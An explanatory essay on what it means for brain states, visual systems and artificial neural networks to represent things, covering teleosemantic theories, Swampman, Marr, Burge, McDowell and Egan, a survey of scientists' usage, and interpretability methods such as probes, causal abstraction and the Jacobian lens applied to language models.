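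One could defend a rule by its usefulness. Neander argues that hers gives the contents that vision scientists need, since they generally suppose that a visual system represents the visible surfaces of things before it represents anything invisible about them. Carolyn Price prefers a theory like Millikan's because it makes better sense of what animals do. Each may be right for her own purposes. But if the content of the firing depends on what we want to explain, causes and functions alone have not fixed it.

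Dennett and David Papineau have suggested that we can accept some indeterminacy in what the inner states of simple animals are about. This seems right for the frog. Once we know what sets off the cells and why snapping has been good for frogs, it is hard to see what we would learn by discovering that the firing "really" meant food. Indeterminacy would be much harder to accept for the woman at the bus stop, because a theory of content for people has to distinguish her belief that the number 12 is coming from the belief that the last bus is coming, even when the number 12 is the last bus.

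### A replica with no past

All these functional theories make content depend on history. In 1987 Davidson imagined that a chance event in a swamp produces an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks and talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice nothing. But no process of selection or learning has shaped his brain, so its states have no functions. If content requires functions, Swampman has no beliefs and does not see a bus even as he steps out of its way. Most people find this hard to accept.

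Part of the reaction may be misplaced. Everyone can agree that Swampman doesn't remember Davidson's wedding, since he wasn't there, and that he is wrong if he thinks of Davidson's house as his own. So some of what we ascribe to people depends on their past. In Dretske's example about functions, a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a replica of his old car, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move. Nobody designed this gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, though we might call it broken.

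Millikan and Neander reply that our reactions to Swampman are no more relevant than the reactions of people in 1700 to a liquid that looked like water but had a different composition. Those people would have wrongly called it water. But this reply depends on "belief" working like "water" and naming whatever underlies the familiar examples. If Lewis was right that "belief" names whatever plays a certain causal role, Swampman's brain states qualify as beliefs immediately, because from then on they have the same causes and effects as Davidson's would have had.

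Shea gives a better reason for including history, at least in simple cases. Imagine two machines that also come into existence by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, and Misser just as reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. If only present abilities mattered, Misser would succeed every time it missed. If another accident turned Catcher into a machine like Misser, then without a history there would be no fact about whether it had started to fail or begun to succeed at something else, so there would be no successes or failures for content to explain. Shea adds that a replica would begin to acquire functions as soon as it began to learn. He allows that a replica of a human being might have contents from the start, because it is conscious or because its thinking is much more sophisticated.

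This concession seems right. If Swampman sees a red bus, presumably it looks to him as if something red is there, and that is hard to describe without giving the state a content. Some of Dretske's later work avoids the difficulty by also denying that Swampman is conscious, but that is at least as hard to believe.

If history does matter, a physiologist could not work out what a brain represents from even a complete examination of its present state. The mechanism for content would have to include part of the past, just as the mechanism for seeing a bus had to include part of the street.

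### From flies to timetables

Even if one of these theories is right about frogs, it would not be a translation, since someone who rejects evolution can say that a frog sees a fly and mean the same as everyone else. At best the theory would establish necessary coextension, meaning that a state could not have the content without the history, or vice versa. That would still be a considerable achievement, because it would provide an answer to those who think that nothing physical could be about anything, without requiring frogs and people to share a type of nerve cell.

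A theory based on causes and functions might not extend to beliefs. Shea sets beliefs aside, and begins his book with a remark by Martin Davies that "huffing and puffing with correlation and function" is unlikely to work for them. Kim Sterelny defends a theory of this kind for innate representations, but expects it to meet "appalling difficulties" with human beliefs and desires.

Papineau's theory starts with beliefs and desires themselves. It says that the content of a desire is the effect for which selection favoured it, and the content of a belief is the condition that must hold if the resulting action is to satisfy the desire. For example, a man who wants food and goes to the fridge will satisfy his desire only if there is food in it, so on this theory he believes that there is food in the fridge. But people can want things that nobody has wanted before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy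 gives the example of wanting to dance round a magnolia tree by starlight with carrots for horns. Such a desire has no past effects for which selection could have favoured it.

A natural response is that people build new thoughts from concepts they already have. The woman's belief that the bus company changed its timetable last year involves the concepts of a company, a timetable and a year, and she can use each of them in many other thoughts. The frog's firing has no parts that can be reused in this way. But timetables have no characteristic look, and bus companies are too recent for natural selection to have given anyone a concept of them. So even if a theory like Neander's or Millikan's gives the content of some simple concepts, someone still has to explain how the others are built from them.

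Millikan argues that something new can have a function if the mechanism that produces it was selected for a more general task. For example, an octopus's skin can produce a pattern that no octopus has ever worn, to match a sea bed that no octopus has ever visited. The pattern is still for camouflage, because selection favoured the mechanism for matching the skin to its surroundings, whatever they are. Similarly, selection may have favoured mechanisms for learning to recognise new kinds of thing, and the functions of what these mechanisms produce may depend on what the learner has encountered. This is plausible for Millikan's own examples, faces and animal species. It is harder to say what the learner has encountered, in the relevant sense, when someone learns about a timetable change from a conversation at a bus stop.

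We used Davidson's standard of rationality to decide what the woman believed at 8.05, choosing the account that made most sense of everything she did. A theory of content instead assigns content to her state based on its history, so the two methods could give different answers. A defender of the theory might then say that the history settles the matter, just as a chemist's analysis settles whether a clear liquid is water. Davidson would say that in that case the theory was no longer about belief.

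## Do theories of vision describe what the perceiver sees?

Vision scientists routinely write that states of the visual system represent edges, distances or faces, although philosophers have not agreed on a theory of content. In the same papers, they describe filters, cells and synapses. If their theories are true, we may already have one vocabulary for both the mechanism and what the perceiver sees. Whether we do depends on what "represents" means in these theories.

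### Marr's three levels

The most influential theory of this kind is David Marr's, which appeared in his book *Vision* in 1982. Marr took vision to be the process of discovering, from images, what is in the world and where it is. He thought that to understand such a process we have to answer questions at three levels:

- At the *computational* level, we ask what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute.
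- At the *algorithmic* level, we ask how the system represents its input and output, and what procedure leads from one to the other.
- At the *implementation* level, we ask what physical parts carry out the procedure.

A cash register adds up prices because the bill should not depend on the order in which the customer unpacks her basket. It can do this in decimal or binary notation, and with cogs or transistors.

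Marr and Ellen Hildreth's account of edge detection has the same structure. The system finds places where the brightness of the image changes sharply. These changes are useful to detect because they tend to occur at boundaries between objects, or where a surface changes colour or slope.

The system blurs the image slightly to remove tiny variations, then finds where the brightness changes most steeply. At such a point the second derivative of the brightness passes through zero. If *I* is the image, *G* is the blur and ∇² adds the second derivatives in the two directions, the system finds points where ∇²(*G* ∗ *I*) changes sign. Marr called these *zero-crossings*. The table shows a simple version for a row of eight points. Each figure in the bottom row is the sum of the two neighbouring points' brightness minus twice the brightness of the point itself.

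| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness after blurring | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second difference | – | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | – |

The sign changes between points 4 and 5, where the brightness jumps from 20 to 40. Marr proposed repeating the procedure with different amounts of blur. If a zero-crossing appears in the same place each time, there is probably a physical edge there.

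Light in the middle of a small patch excites some cells in the retina, and light around the middle inhibits them. Other cells have the opposite arrangement. Marr suggested that one type carries the positive values and the other the negative ones. A cell in the cortex that responded only when neighbouring cells of both types were active would then signal a zero-crossing.

The three levels are not fully independent. Dana Ballard points out, in an essay that Noe and Thompson reprint, that the most efficient procedure depends on the machine. For example, an animal that can move its eyes several times a second has less need to store a detailed image, because it can look again.

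Nobody sees zero-crossings, so the early stages of Marr's theory don't describe what the woman sees. The later stages, which represent the distance and slope of each visible surface and then whole objects, look more promising. But even a detailed representation of a scene might not match what the viewer takes herself to see. In an experiment Ballard describes, people searched a drawing for a hidden face, and their eyes landed on it many times before they reported it. In another experiment, John Grimes altered photographs while viewers' eyes were moving, and about 30 per cent of them failed to report that a huge green parrot had turned crimson. These viewers presumably saw the parrot both before and after the change, but they did not see *that* it had changed colour. A theory of how their visual systems represented its colour at each moment might be correct and still not explain that difference.

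### McDowell on what enables an animal to see

John McDowell argued in "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (1994) that states inside the visual system have content only in an "as if" sense. He began with the title of a paper by Lettvin and colleagues, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain." Dennett had recommended changing this to what the eye tells the frog. McDowell thought the change was a mistake, because the signals go from one part of the frog to another, and if anything tells the frog about flies, it is the pond around it. He held that the eye telling the brain and the pond telling the frog are both metaphors, but that the second rests on the literal truth that the frog becomes informed about its surroundings. In his view, no such truth underlies the first, because the eye and the brain react to the physical structure of their inputs, which means nothing to them.

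He did not think scientists should therefore stop talking about representations. If a frog contained nothing but uniform jelly, its skill at catching flies would be a mystery. Nobody knows how to explain that skill without describing the machinery as if it interpreted signals and issued instructions. The physiology also limits what we can say the frog learns, since its eye reacts to any small moving speck.

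McDowell's main point is that a theory like Marr's gives an *enabling* explanation of seeing, not a *constitutive* one. *A crítica de Mcdowell à concepção dennettiana da percepção* (Miguens, 2010) describes a constitutive explanation as one about what the mind is, not what makes it possible. A mechanic who explains the engine tells us what enables a bus to run as the number 12, but running as the number 12 consists in carrying passengers along a certain route. Similarly, McDowell thought that an animal's seeing consists in being open to its environment, as part of living competently in it.

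McDowell used the distinction between animals and the machinery inside them to settle a disagreement between Marr and the psychologist James Gibson. Gibson had said that animals simply pick up information about their surroundings without processing it. Marr replied that Gibson had badly underestimated how hard it is to extract that information from light. According to McDowell, Gibson was right that animals do not process the information, but the machinery inside them does, and Marr was right about how hard that is.

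This is more generous to scientists than Bennett and Hacker's view that such talk is senseless. However, whether an "as if" description is appropriate depends on the facts. We can describe a sunflower as if it wanted light, but botanists explain its movement by differences in growth between the two sides of the stem. In Marr's case, the relevant facts are that zero-crossings usually occur where there are edges, and that later stages of the system rely on this. Shea and others think representing consists in facts of that kind. McDowell disagrees because the system doesn't understand its own states. But a map literally represents a coastline without understanding anything. McDowell could say that a map represents only because people read it, whereas nobody reads the cells in a frog's retina. The disagreement is then about whether there can be content that nobody understands, and further facts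 about frogs seem unlikely to resolve it.

### Burge on constancy

Tyler Burge takes scientists' talk of representation literally. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) and *Perception: First Form of Mind* (2022), he holds that perceptual psychologists ascribe states that can be accurate or inaccurate, and that these states belong to the individual animal as well as to its visual system. On this reading, a theory of vision describes how things look to the woman.

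Burge's mark of perception is *perceptual constancy*, the capacity to represent a property as the same although the stimulation of the sense organs varies. Size is a good example. The angle that an object takes up in the visual field is, for small angles measured in radians, roughly its height divided by its distance:

*θ* ≈ *h* / *d*

A bus three metres high takes up 0.03 radians at 100 metres and 0.06 at 50 metres. Its image on the woman's retina doubles in height as it approaches, but the bus doesn't seem to her to be growing. The usual explanation is that her visual system combines the angle with an estimate of distance, *d′*, to reach an estimate of height:

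*h′* = *θ* × *d′*

Multiplying the angle by the distance gives the bus a height of 0.03 × 100 = 3 metres when it is 100 metres away and 0.06 × 50 = 3 metres when it is 50 metres away. The angle alone would not be enough to work out the height, since a toy bus 30 centimetres high also takes up 0.03 radians at 10 metres.

The estimate can be wrong. Goldhaber (2019), in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, cites measurements in which a stationary viewer sees 100 metres as about 79 metres. If the woman's visual system used that figure, the bus would look about 2.4 metres high. Her perception would be inaccurate even though her eyes had registered the angle correctly.

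Constancy also helps causal theories explain why a perceptual state is about a bus and not about the light on the retina. The retinal image changes as the bus approaches, but the bus's height stays the same, and so does the woman's impression of that height. But constancy can't be enough for perception, because a surveyor's instrument can calculate a building's height from any distance, and nobody thinks it perceives the building. Burge can answer that perception belongs to individuals that eat, mate and find their way about, and that they mostly perceive the kinds of properties that matter in these activities. That seems right, but it means that this calculation alone doesn't distinguish seeing from measuring.

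Burge denies that scientists need philosophers to explain representation in other terms. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he says that the notion is justified by its use in successful scientific explanations, and that attempts to "naturalise" it rest on a dogma. He adds that biological functions are unsuitable for reducing representation, because they concern what is useful to an animal, whereas the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". For example, a rabbit that saw a hawk in every passing shadow might live longer than its neighbours, but it would usually be mistaken.

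Hill (2022), in *Perceptual Experience*, agrees with Burge that psychologists need the notion of representation, because the notion of information can't account for the fact that someone looking at an apple tree sees the tree and not the images on her retinas. Unlike Burge, he then tries to explain representation in terms of functions, which is a reasonable thing to attempt. Physicists used the notion of temperature successfully before anyone connected it with the motion of molecules, but their success did not show that there was nothing left to explain. Burge has shown that psychology can be respectable without a reduction, but he allows that one is possible in principle.

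### Egan on content as a gloss

Frances Egan's "How to Think about Mental Content" (2014) offers a third reading, which she develops in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). She thinks the theory proper specifies a mathematical function, the procedure that computes it, the structures that carry the inputs and outputs, and some facts about the normal environment. Everyday content, such as "edge" or "three metres high", belongs to a *gloss* that theorists add to connect the theory with their original question of how people see edges and sizes.

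Marr's edge detector illustrates the view. According to the theory proper, it computes ∇²(*G* ∗ *I*), and it would do so in any environment. In a world where sharp changes in brightness nearly always came from shadows, we would say that it represented shadows, but the mathematics would be the same. Similarly, the formula for size constancy multiplies two numbers. A taxi meter that multiplied speed by time would compute the same function, but the product would be the distance travelled rather than the height of a bus.

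Egan can also accept both "food" and "small dark moving thing" as the content of the frog's neural firing, because she treats them as glosses that serve different explanations.

Burge would object that psychologists are trying to explain why people see sizes accurately or inaccurately, and that mathematics alone leaves this out. The multiplication 0.03 × 79 = 2.37 is correct, and the error appears only when we compare the result with the height of the bus. Egan can accept this, because she thinks accuracy belongs to the question psychologists ask, which the theory proper can answer with the help of facts about the environment. But we have to compare the result with the bus's height, not with its distance or the size of the image, and Egan thinks our interests as theorists determine that choice. Size constancy provides a better reason for it, since the result stays the same as the distance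 and the image change, and varies when the height does. So her account is more convincing about the frog's retina than about the woman's perception of the bus.

### Seeing and seeming to see

If Burge is right, a theory of vision ascribes the same perceptual state to the woman whether she is looking at a bus or at a life-size advertisement that sends the same light to her eyes. Disjunctivists disagree. They hold that when it looks to someone as if there is a bus, either she is seeing a bus or she merely seems to see one, and that seeing a bus and having a perfectly matching hallucination share no fundamental kind of state. Many say the same about seeing a bus and having an illusion of one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Snowdon as saying that the experience of someone who really perceives "in its nature reaches out to and involves the perceived external object".

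McDowell holds a view of this kind because seeing the bus puts the woman in a position to know that it is there. If her experience gave her no more than the advertisement would have, it is difficult to see how it could do that.

In 2005 Burge argued that disjunctivism conflicts with vision science. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If a perceiver's psychological condition is the same at the outset, the same stimulation of her sense organs produces the same kind of perceptual state, unless something malfunctions or interferes.
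2. The same stimulation can lead to an accurate perception on one occasion and an inaccurate one on another.
3. So an accurate perception and an inaccurate one can be states of the same kind.

Burge calls the first premise the *proximality principle*, because scientists call stimulation at the sense organs "proximal". It is similar to Teller's identity proposition. Burge thinks scientists have to assume it, because they are looking for the rules by which the visual system gets from light at the eyes to a perception. The second premise has plenty of evidence. Goldhaber's example is a chair 15 metres away and a larger chair 20 metres away. Without landmarks, a stationary viewer can't tell them apart, so at least one will look the wrong size or the wrong distance away.

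McDowell replied in 2010 that the conclusion doesn't contradict his view, because he and the scientists are classifying different things. His reply relies on the fact that two items can belong to the same kind for one purpose and to different kinds for another. If a forger copies a bus ticket perfectly, a chemist who studies paper and ink will put the two tickets in the same class and an inspector will not, but neither is mistaken.

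Burge replied in 2011 that his definition of disjunctivism does cover McDowell's version, and objected mainly to the claim that perceptual psychology is irrelevant to it. In *Tyler Burge on disjunctivism (II)*, McDowell (2013) again defended the view that disjunctivism and perceptual psychology are compatible. Goldhaber surveys the scientific literature in support of McDowell, and concludes that the kinds of state psychologists use have no implications for the kinds that matter to a theory of knowledge. *Disjunctivism and Cartesian Idealization* makes the related suggestion that scientists draw a sharp boundary between mind and world to simplify what they study, and that philosophers need not draw it in the same place.

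Burge and McDowell seem to agree on the facts of the case. Both can accept that the advertisement affects the woman's eyes and cortex just as a bus would, that she can't tell the difference, and that she will put out her arm either way. It is hard to think of an experiment whose result would surprise only one of them. Both also think the kind of state she is in depends partly on things outside her head. Burge includes the surroundings in which she and her ancestors acquired their perceptual capacities, and McDowell includes the bus in front of her now. They differ because Burge wants to explain how her perceptions arise and McDowell wants to explain how they give her knowledge.

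The separation is not complete, however, because facts about how the woman's visual system works do matter to what she knows. If a psychologist found that she takes any large red vehicle for a bus, we might doubt whether she knew that a real bus was one, even when she was looking at it. And a disjunctivist who denied that the two cases share any psychological state would struggle to explain why she puts out her arm in both. Burge's objection succeeds against that version of disjunctivism, but McDowell doesn't need that version.

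### What researchers mean by "representation"

Burge, Egan and McDowell all make claims about what scientists are doing when they speak of representations. Favela and Machery (2023) tried to find out with a survey, reported in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised on blogs and mailing lists. In all, 736 people completed the survey. They analysed responses from the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers who met the inclusion criteria.

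Participants read short descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures, usually of faces. They then rated, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), whether the brain's response *represented* the stimulus, *was about* it, *identified* it, *carried information* about it, *responded* to it or *processed* it. There were four studies:

| Study | What participants read | Main result for "represents" |
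|---|---|---|
| 1 | The response came from a single neuron or from a whole area | No clear difference |
| 2 | The area responded only to faces, or to faces and houses | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; the difference for neuroscientists was not significant |
| 3 | The response merely correlated with faces, or also played a part in a wider network | No difference found |
| 4 | An area that responded to faces responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to disagree that it misrepresented the house |

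An overwhelming majority in all three disciplines said that cognition involves representations. But in the first three studies, neuroscientists and psychologists were on average close to neutral about whether the brain's response represented the stimulus. They were more willing to say that it responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it. Their answers clustered around the middle, so the neutral average did not come from two opposed camps. In Study 2, the effect for psychologists was only about 0.3 of a standard deviation.

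Favela and Machery conclude that the concept may be imprecise, and that scientists should consider reforming or abandoning it. Their earlier preprint, *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), went further and called the concept's use "unclear and confused". The results don't clearly support even the weaker claim. Someone may neither agree nor disagree because her concept is vague, or because she has too little information to apply a precise one. If we know only that a man lives alone, we should be unsure whether he is a bachelor, but not because "bachelor" is vague. A psychologist who accepted Burge's account would want to know whether the response stayed the same when the face was further away or in shadow, and the descriptions didn't include this information. Study 4 has a similar problem, because a neuroscientist might regard a single response to a house as noise.

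The survey asked about the responses of particular neurons and brain areas, while Burge is mainly concerned with how psychologists explain a perceiver's accurate and inaccurate perceptions, so the reluctance to speak of misrepresentation may not be evidence against him. McDowell could welcome the preference for causal words. Egan's view suggests a further experiment in which researchers are told what the explanation is for. If content is a gloss that depends on what we want to explain, they should then become less neutral.

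Commentators have responded to the findings in different ways. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, objects to calling the wide use of the word "representation" "mainstream representationalism" when it isn't clear what its users are committed to. *Representation crisis* (2024) praises the study for including several disciplines, but holds that mental representations belong to whole people who have grown up in a culture and not to neural processes, a view closer to McDowell's. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, proposes a taxonomy of the ways researchers use the term, so that they can say which one they mean. The taxonomy would not have to assume that any of these uses refers to something real.

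## When does a part of an AI model represent something?

People who study artificial neural networks talk about representations as freely as vision scientists do. They can also read every number inside a network exactly, change any of them and run the same input again. If representations were hard to identify in brains only because physiologists can record from so few cells, the difficulty should disappear in artificial networks.

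A *neural network* is a computer program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are mostly right. The *activations* are the numbers the units produce for a particular input. When the input changes from a photograph of a bus to one of a lorry, the activations change but the weights stay the same.

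A *language model* is a neural network that continues text. The program first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model has a long list of activations. Every layer updates this list, and the model uses the final version to calculate how likely each possible next token is.

### Finding a property and using it

Suppose a network sorts photographs by whether they were taken during the day or at night, and an engineer wonders whether it also represents buses. She shows it several thousand photographs, records the activations in a middle layer, and trains a second, smaller program, called a *probe*, to tell from those activations alone whether a photograph contains a bus. If the probe classifies 95 per cent of new photographs correctly, the activations carry information about buses, at least in the sense that knowing them changes the probability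 that a photograph contains a bus.

The probe's success doesn't show that the network uses this information. The middle layer may preserve many details of each photograph only because training didn't remove them. The probe may also be working out the information itself. A powerful enough probe could extract all the photograph's information about the bus directly from the pixels, but that would be no evidence that the network had extracted it.

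To learn whether the network uses the information, the engineer has to *intervene*, which means changing some activations during a run and seeing how the output changes. She might remove whatever the probe relies on and check whether the network can still distinguish day from night. Salzman and colleagues also intervened when they went from recording MT neurons in monkeys to stimulating them.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding built this point into a test in "Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing" (2023). On Harding's account, some activations represent a property only if they meet three conditions:

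1. The activations carry information about the property.
2. The network uses that information to perform its task.
3. The activations can misrepresent the property.

A probe provides evidence for the first condition, and an intervention provides evidence for the second. The third condition, which gave Dretske so much trouble, is that a state with content must be capable of being wrong. Suppose a network that counts buses is shown a photograph of a red shed. The photograph puts the network into the state that buses usually produce, and the network adds one to its total. It is then natural to say that the network misrepresented the shed as a bus. If the photograph had merely disrupted the network's activations, we would have no particular mistake to attribute to it.

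The second condition is hard to test because an intervention may change more than the researcher intended. In one method, iterative null space projection, researchers train a probe to find a property, delete from the activations whatever the probe relied on, and repeat with new probes until none succeeds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports Harding's argument that this method can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from other contents that tend to go with it. For example, if most of the buses in the photographs are red, deleting what helps a probe find buses will also delete much of what would help it find red things. If the network then does worse, we still don't know whether it had been using information about buses or about redness.

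An engineer can often distinguish such possibilities by adding photographs of green buses and fire engines. But she can't use more photographs to distinguish "bus" from "thing that looks exactly like a bus", for the same reason that nobody could distinguish "food" from "small dark moving thing" by examining the frog. We can use Harding's conditions to decide when it is reasonable to ascribe some content to a state, but choosing between contents still depends partly on the theories discussed earlier.

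### What is a feature?

Researchers usually describe what a network represents in terms of *features*. Williams and colleagues observe that "feature" sometimes refers to something inside the network (a vehicle) and sometimes to a property of the input (a content), such as being a curve or expressing a positive sentiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the word both ways. They introduce features as variables in the network's computation that researchers have to discover, much as physicists discovered subatomic particles. A few pages later, they say that patterns of activation represent features. Either use is harmless alone, but combining them implies that features represent features.

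The ambiguity matters when researchers ask which vehicles a network has. Early studies of image classifiers suggested that single units carried contents such as "red" or "vertical edge". Many researchers now think the vehicles are usually *directions*, which are combinations of activations across many units. In a layer with only two units, for example, something red might add 1 to both activations, while a vertical edge might add 1 to the first and subtract 1 from the second. Neither unit alone indicates redness, because the first also rises for a vertical edge and the second stays at zero for something red with a vertical edge. But the sum of the activations depends only on redness, and their difference depends only on the edge.

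This toy case has as many directions as units. Larger networks may represent many more contents than they have units by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another, an arrangement called *superposition*. An engineer who looked only at single units could then miss most of what the network represents. Even if she had guessed correctly which contents the network had learned, she would be wrong about the vehicles that carry them.

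### Matching a network with a procedure

Researchers often want to say that a network follows a certain procedure, with particular activations holding the intermediate results. *Causal abstraction* is a formal account of when this is true. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined it for causal models in general in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks.

Suppose an engineer is studying a network that adds three numbers. She suspects that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result, and that a certain group of activations holds the partial sum. She runs the network on 2 + 3 + 4 and gets 9, then on 1 + 6 + 8 and gets 15. The partial sum should have been 5 in the first run and 7 in the second. She then runs 2 + 3 + 4 again, but replaces the group of activations with their values from the second run. If she is right, the network should now give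 7 + 4 = 11.

Since 11 is not the answer to either problem, the network would be unlikely to give it for some other reason. Different hypotheses about what the activations hold also predict different answers:

| If the replaced activations hold | The new output should be |
|---|---|
| the first number | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 |
| the second number | 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 |
| the sum of the first two | 7 + 4 = 11 |
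| the sum of the last two | 2 + 14 = 16 |
| the final total | 15 |
| nothing that the network uses | 9 |

To put the claim in general terms, let *N*(*x*; *h* ← *h*(*x*′)) be the network's output for input *x* when the activations *h* have the values they would have had for input *x*′. Let *A*(*x*; *S* ← *S*(*x*′)) be the result of doing the same thing to the partial sum *S* in the procedure. The activations play the role of the partial sum if, for every pair of inputs:

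*N*(*x*; *h* ← *h*(*x*′)) = *A*(*x*; *S* ← *S*(*x*′))

Researchers can't check every pair, so they test many and report how often the two sides agree, a measure called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

A good result is evidence for all three of Harding's conditions. The activations vary with the partial sum, and the network's answer depends on them. After the replacement, the activations correspond to a partial sum of 7 even though the first two numbers, 2 and 3, add up to 5. The network then gives the wrong answer that this mistake would produce.

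If the partial sum lies along a direction, the engineer can't replace it by replacing whole units. She has to describe the layer in different coordinates, as we did when we rewrote two activations as their sum and difference, make the replacement there, and convert the result back into ordinary activations. What she finds depends on which changes of coordinates she allows.

### A match that is too easy to find

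Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is close to worthless without a restriction on the coordinates. They assume that one could list the possible inputs, that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that every output can result from some state of each layer. They also assume that the network gives the right answers and has room for the procedure's steps in the right order. Under these assumptions, every procedure that gives the right answers is a causal abstraction of the network. The adding network would match both the procedure that starts with the first two numbers and the one that starts with the last two.

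This is possible, roughly, because each input produces unique activations in every layer, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them. The map can then assign to each replacement a set of activations that happens to produce the answer the procedure requires, because some set always does. Similarly, someone with a long enough codebook can read any message in a shopping list, but the message comes from the codebook. Hilary Putnam made a similar point in 1988. He argued that an ordinary rock runs every program of a certain simple kind if we may match physical states with computational ones however we please.

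A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. One of their tasks used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a competent model continues with "Juana". The procedure they tested records the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose a name. They applied it to language models of four sizes, all small by current standards. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet the most complex maps matched the procedure to models of every size, and did so perfectly or almost perfectly when the models' weights were still random. An untrained model can't complete the sentence correctly, so it can't be using the order of the names to do so.

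Their other main task was to decide whether two pairs of items were both matched or both mismatched. On this task, a complicated map achieved over 80 per cent accuracy with an untrained network. But for a procedure that began by copying the first item, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every map they tried, which they attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues had used linear ones, such as the change to sum and difference. With a linear map, Sutter and colleagues came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained language model, and the match improved during training roughly as the model itself did. Linear maps also suit the way networks compute. Each unit begins by adding up weighted activations from the layer before, so the next layer can pick out a property that lies along a direction in a single step.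 But several layers together can unscramble much more complicated arrangements, and researchers have found evidence that networks store some concepts in such arrangements. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case, but admit that they can't formally justify the choice. Researchers had already had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and did not settle it.

It might be better to require that the map work in cases unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, accuracy was low. A codebook compiled to produce the desired messages would fail in the same way. This requirement is principled, since we expect the same of any empirical mapping between two descriptions. But it leaves open how different the new cases must be. Some of the complicated maps did work on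 new examples that resembled the old ones, even in untrained networks.

Causal abstraction can still be useful. Lewis's toy theory of rain and umbrellas also fitted too many states until we added more of what we know about belief. Similarly, a match between a network and a procedure is informative only when combined with an account of how networks store information, which the match itself can't supply.

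### How many features does a network have?

Even if we agree to look for directions, we still have to decide how many to look for. Many researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that learns a collection of directions from a network's activations and approximates each set of activations by adding up only a few of them. The engineer chooses the size of the collection. A small collection might have one direction for road vehicles. A larger one might have separate directions for buses and lorries, and an even larger one might separate buses seen from the front from buses seen from the side. Researchers call this *feature splitting*.

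Researchers often take feature splitting as a sign that they have not yet found the network's true features. Williams and colleagues question whether a single true set exists. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity when explaining a reflex, and as the work of ion channels when explaining the firing itself, without deciding which description is the real one. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps us understand, predict and change what the network does, and they expect the best division to vary with the purpose.

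Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hold that each network contains a unique idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its *ur-explanation*. They count a researcher's explanation as faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation at every step, not only in the final output.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. Directions for "vehicle" and "bus" can both be correct, just as a map of counties and a map of parishes can. The hypotheses in the table about the adding network do compete, because they predict different numbers, and 11 and 16 can't both be correct whatever our purposes are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that some explanations give the same outputs as the network but are still false of it. But their standard of matching the activations at each layer isn't enough to determine the right level of detail, since a complete list of activations would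 match perfectly and explain nothing. They accept that a good explanation also compresses what it explains, but how much it should compress seems to depend on what we want it for.

### From spiders to ants

A recent study of Anthropic's Claude models illustrates both how far these methods can now go and where they stop. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that dispose a model to say particular words. They calculated how a very small change in the activations at one token would affect the final layer's activations at that token and every later one, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. For layer *ℓ*, this gives a table of numbers:

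*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

Here *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) is the list of activations at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, and *t*′ is either *t* or a later token. If we multiply a set of activations by *J*(*ℓ*) and apply the model's usual final step, we get a score for every token in its vocabulary. High scores go to words that those activations would, on average, make the model more likely to output, either immediately or later. The researchers called their method the *Jacobian lens* because *J* is a table of derivatives known as a Jacobian.

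Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". In the middle layers, the lens gave a high score to "spider", a word that occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. This is evidence only that one can find "spider" in the activations. The researchers then measured how far the activations extended along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, changing nothing else. The model now answered "6".

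Across fifty such questions, each with a different unspoken step, the swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes swaps like these as an experiment that neuroscientists would like to do but still cannot. The electric current in the MT experiments affected every neuron near the electrode, whereas Gurnee and colleagues could alter the activations along only two directions.

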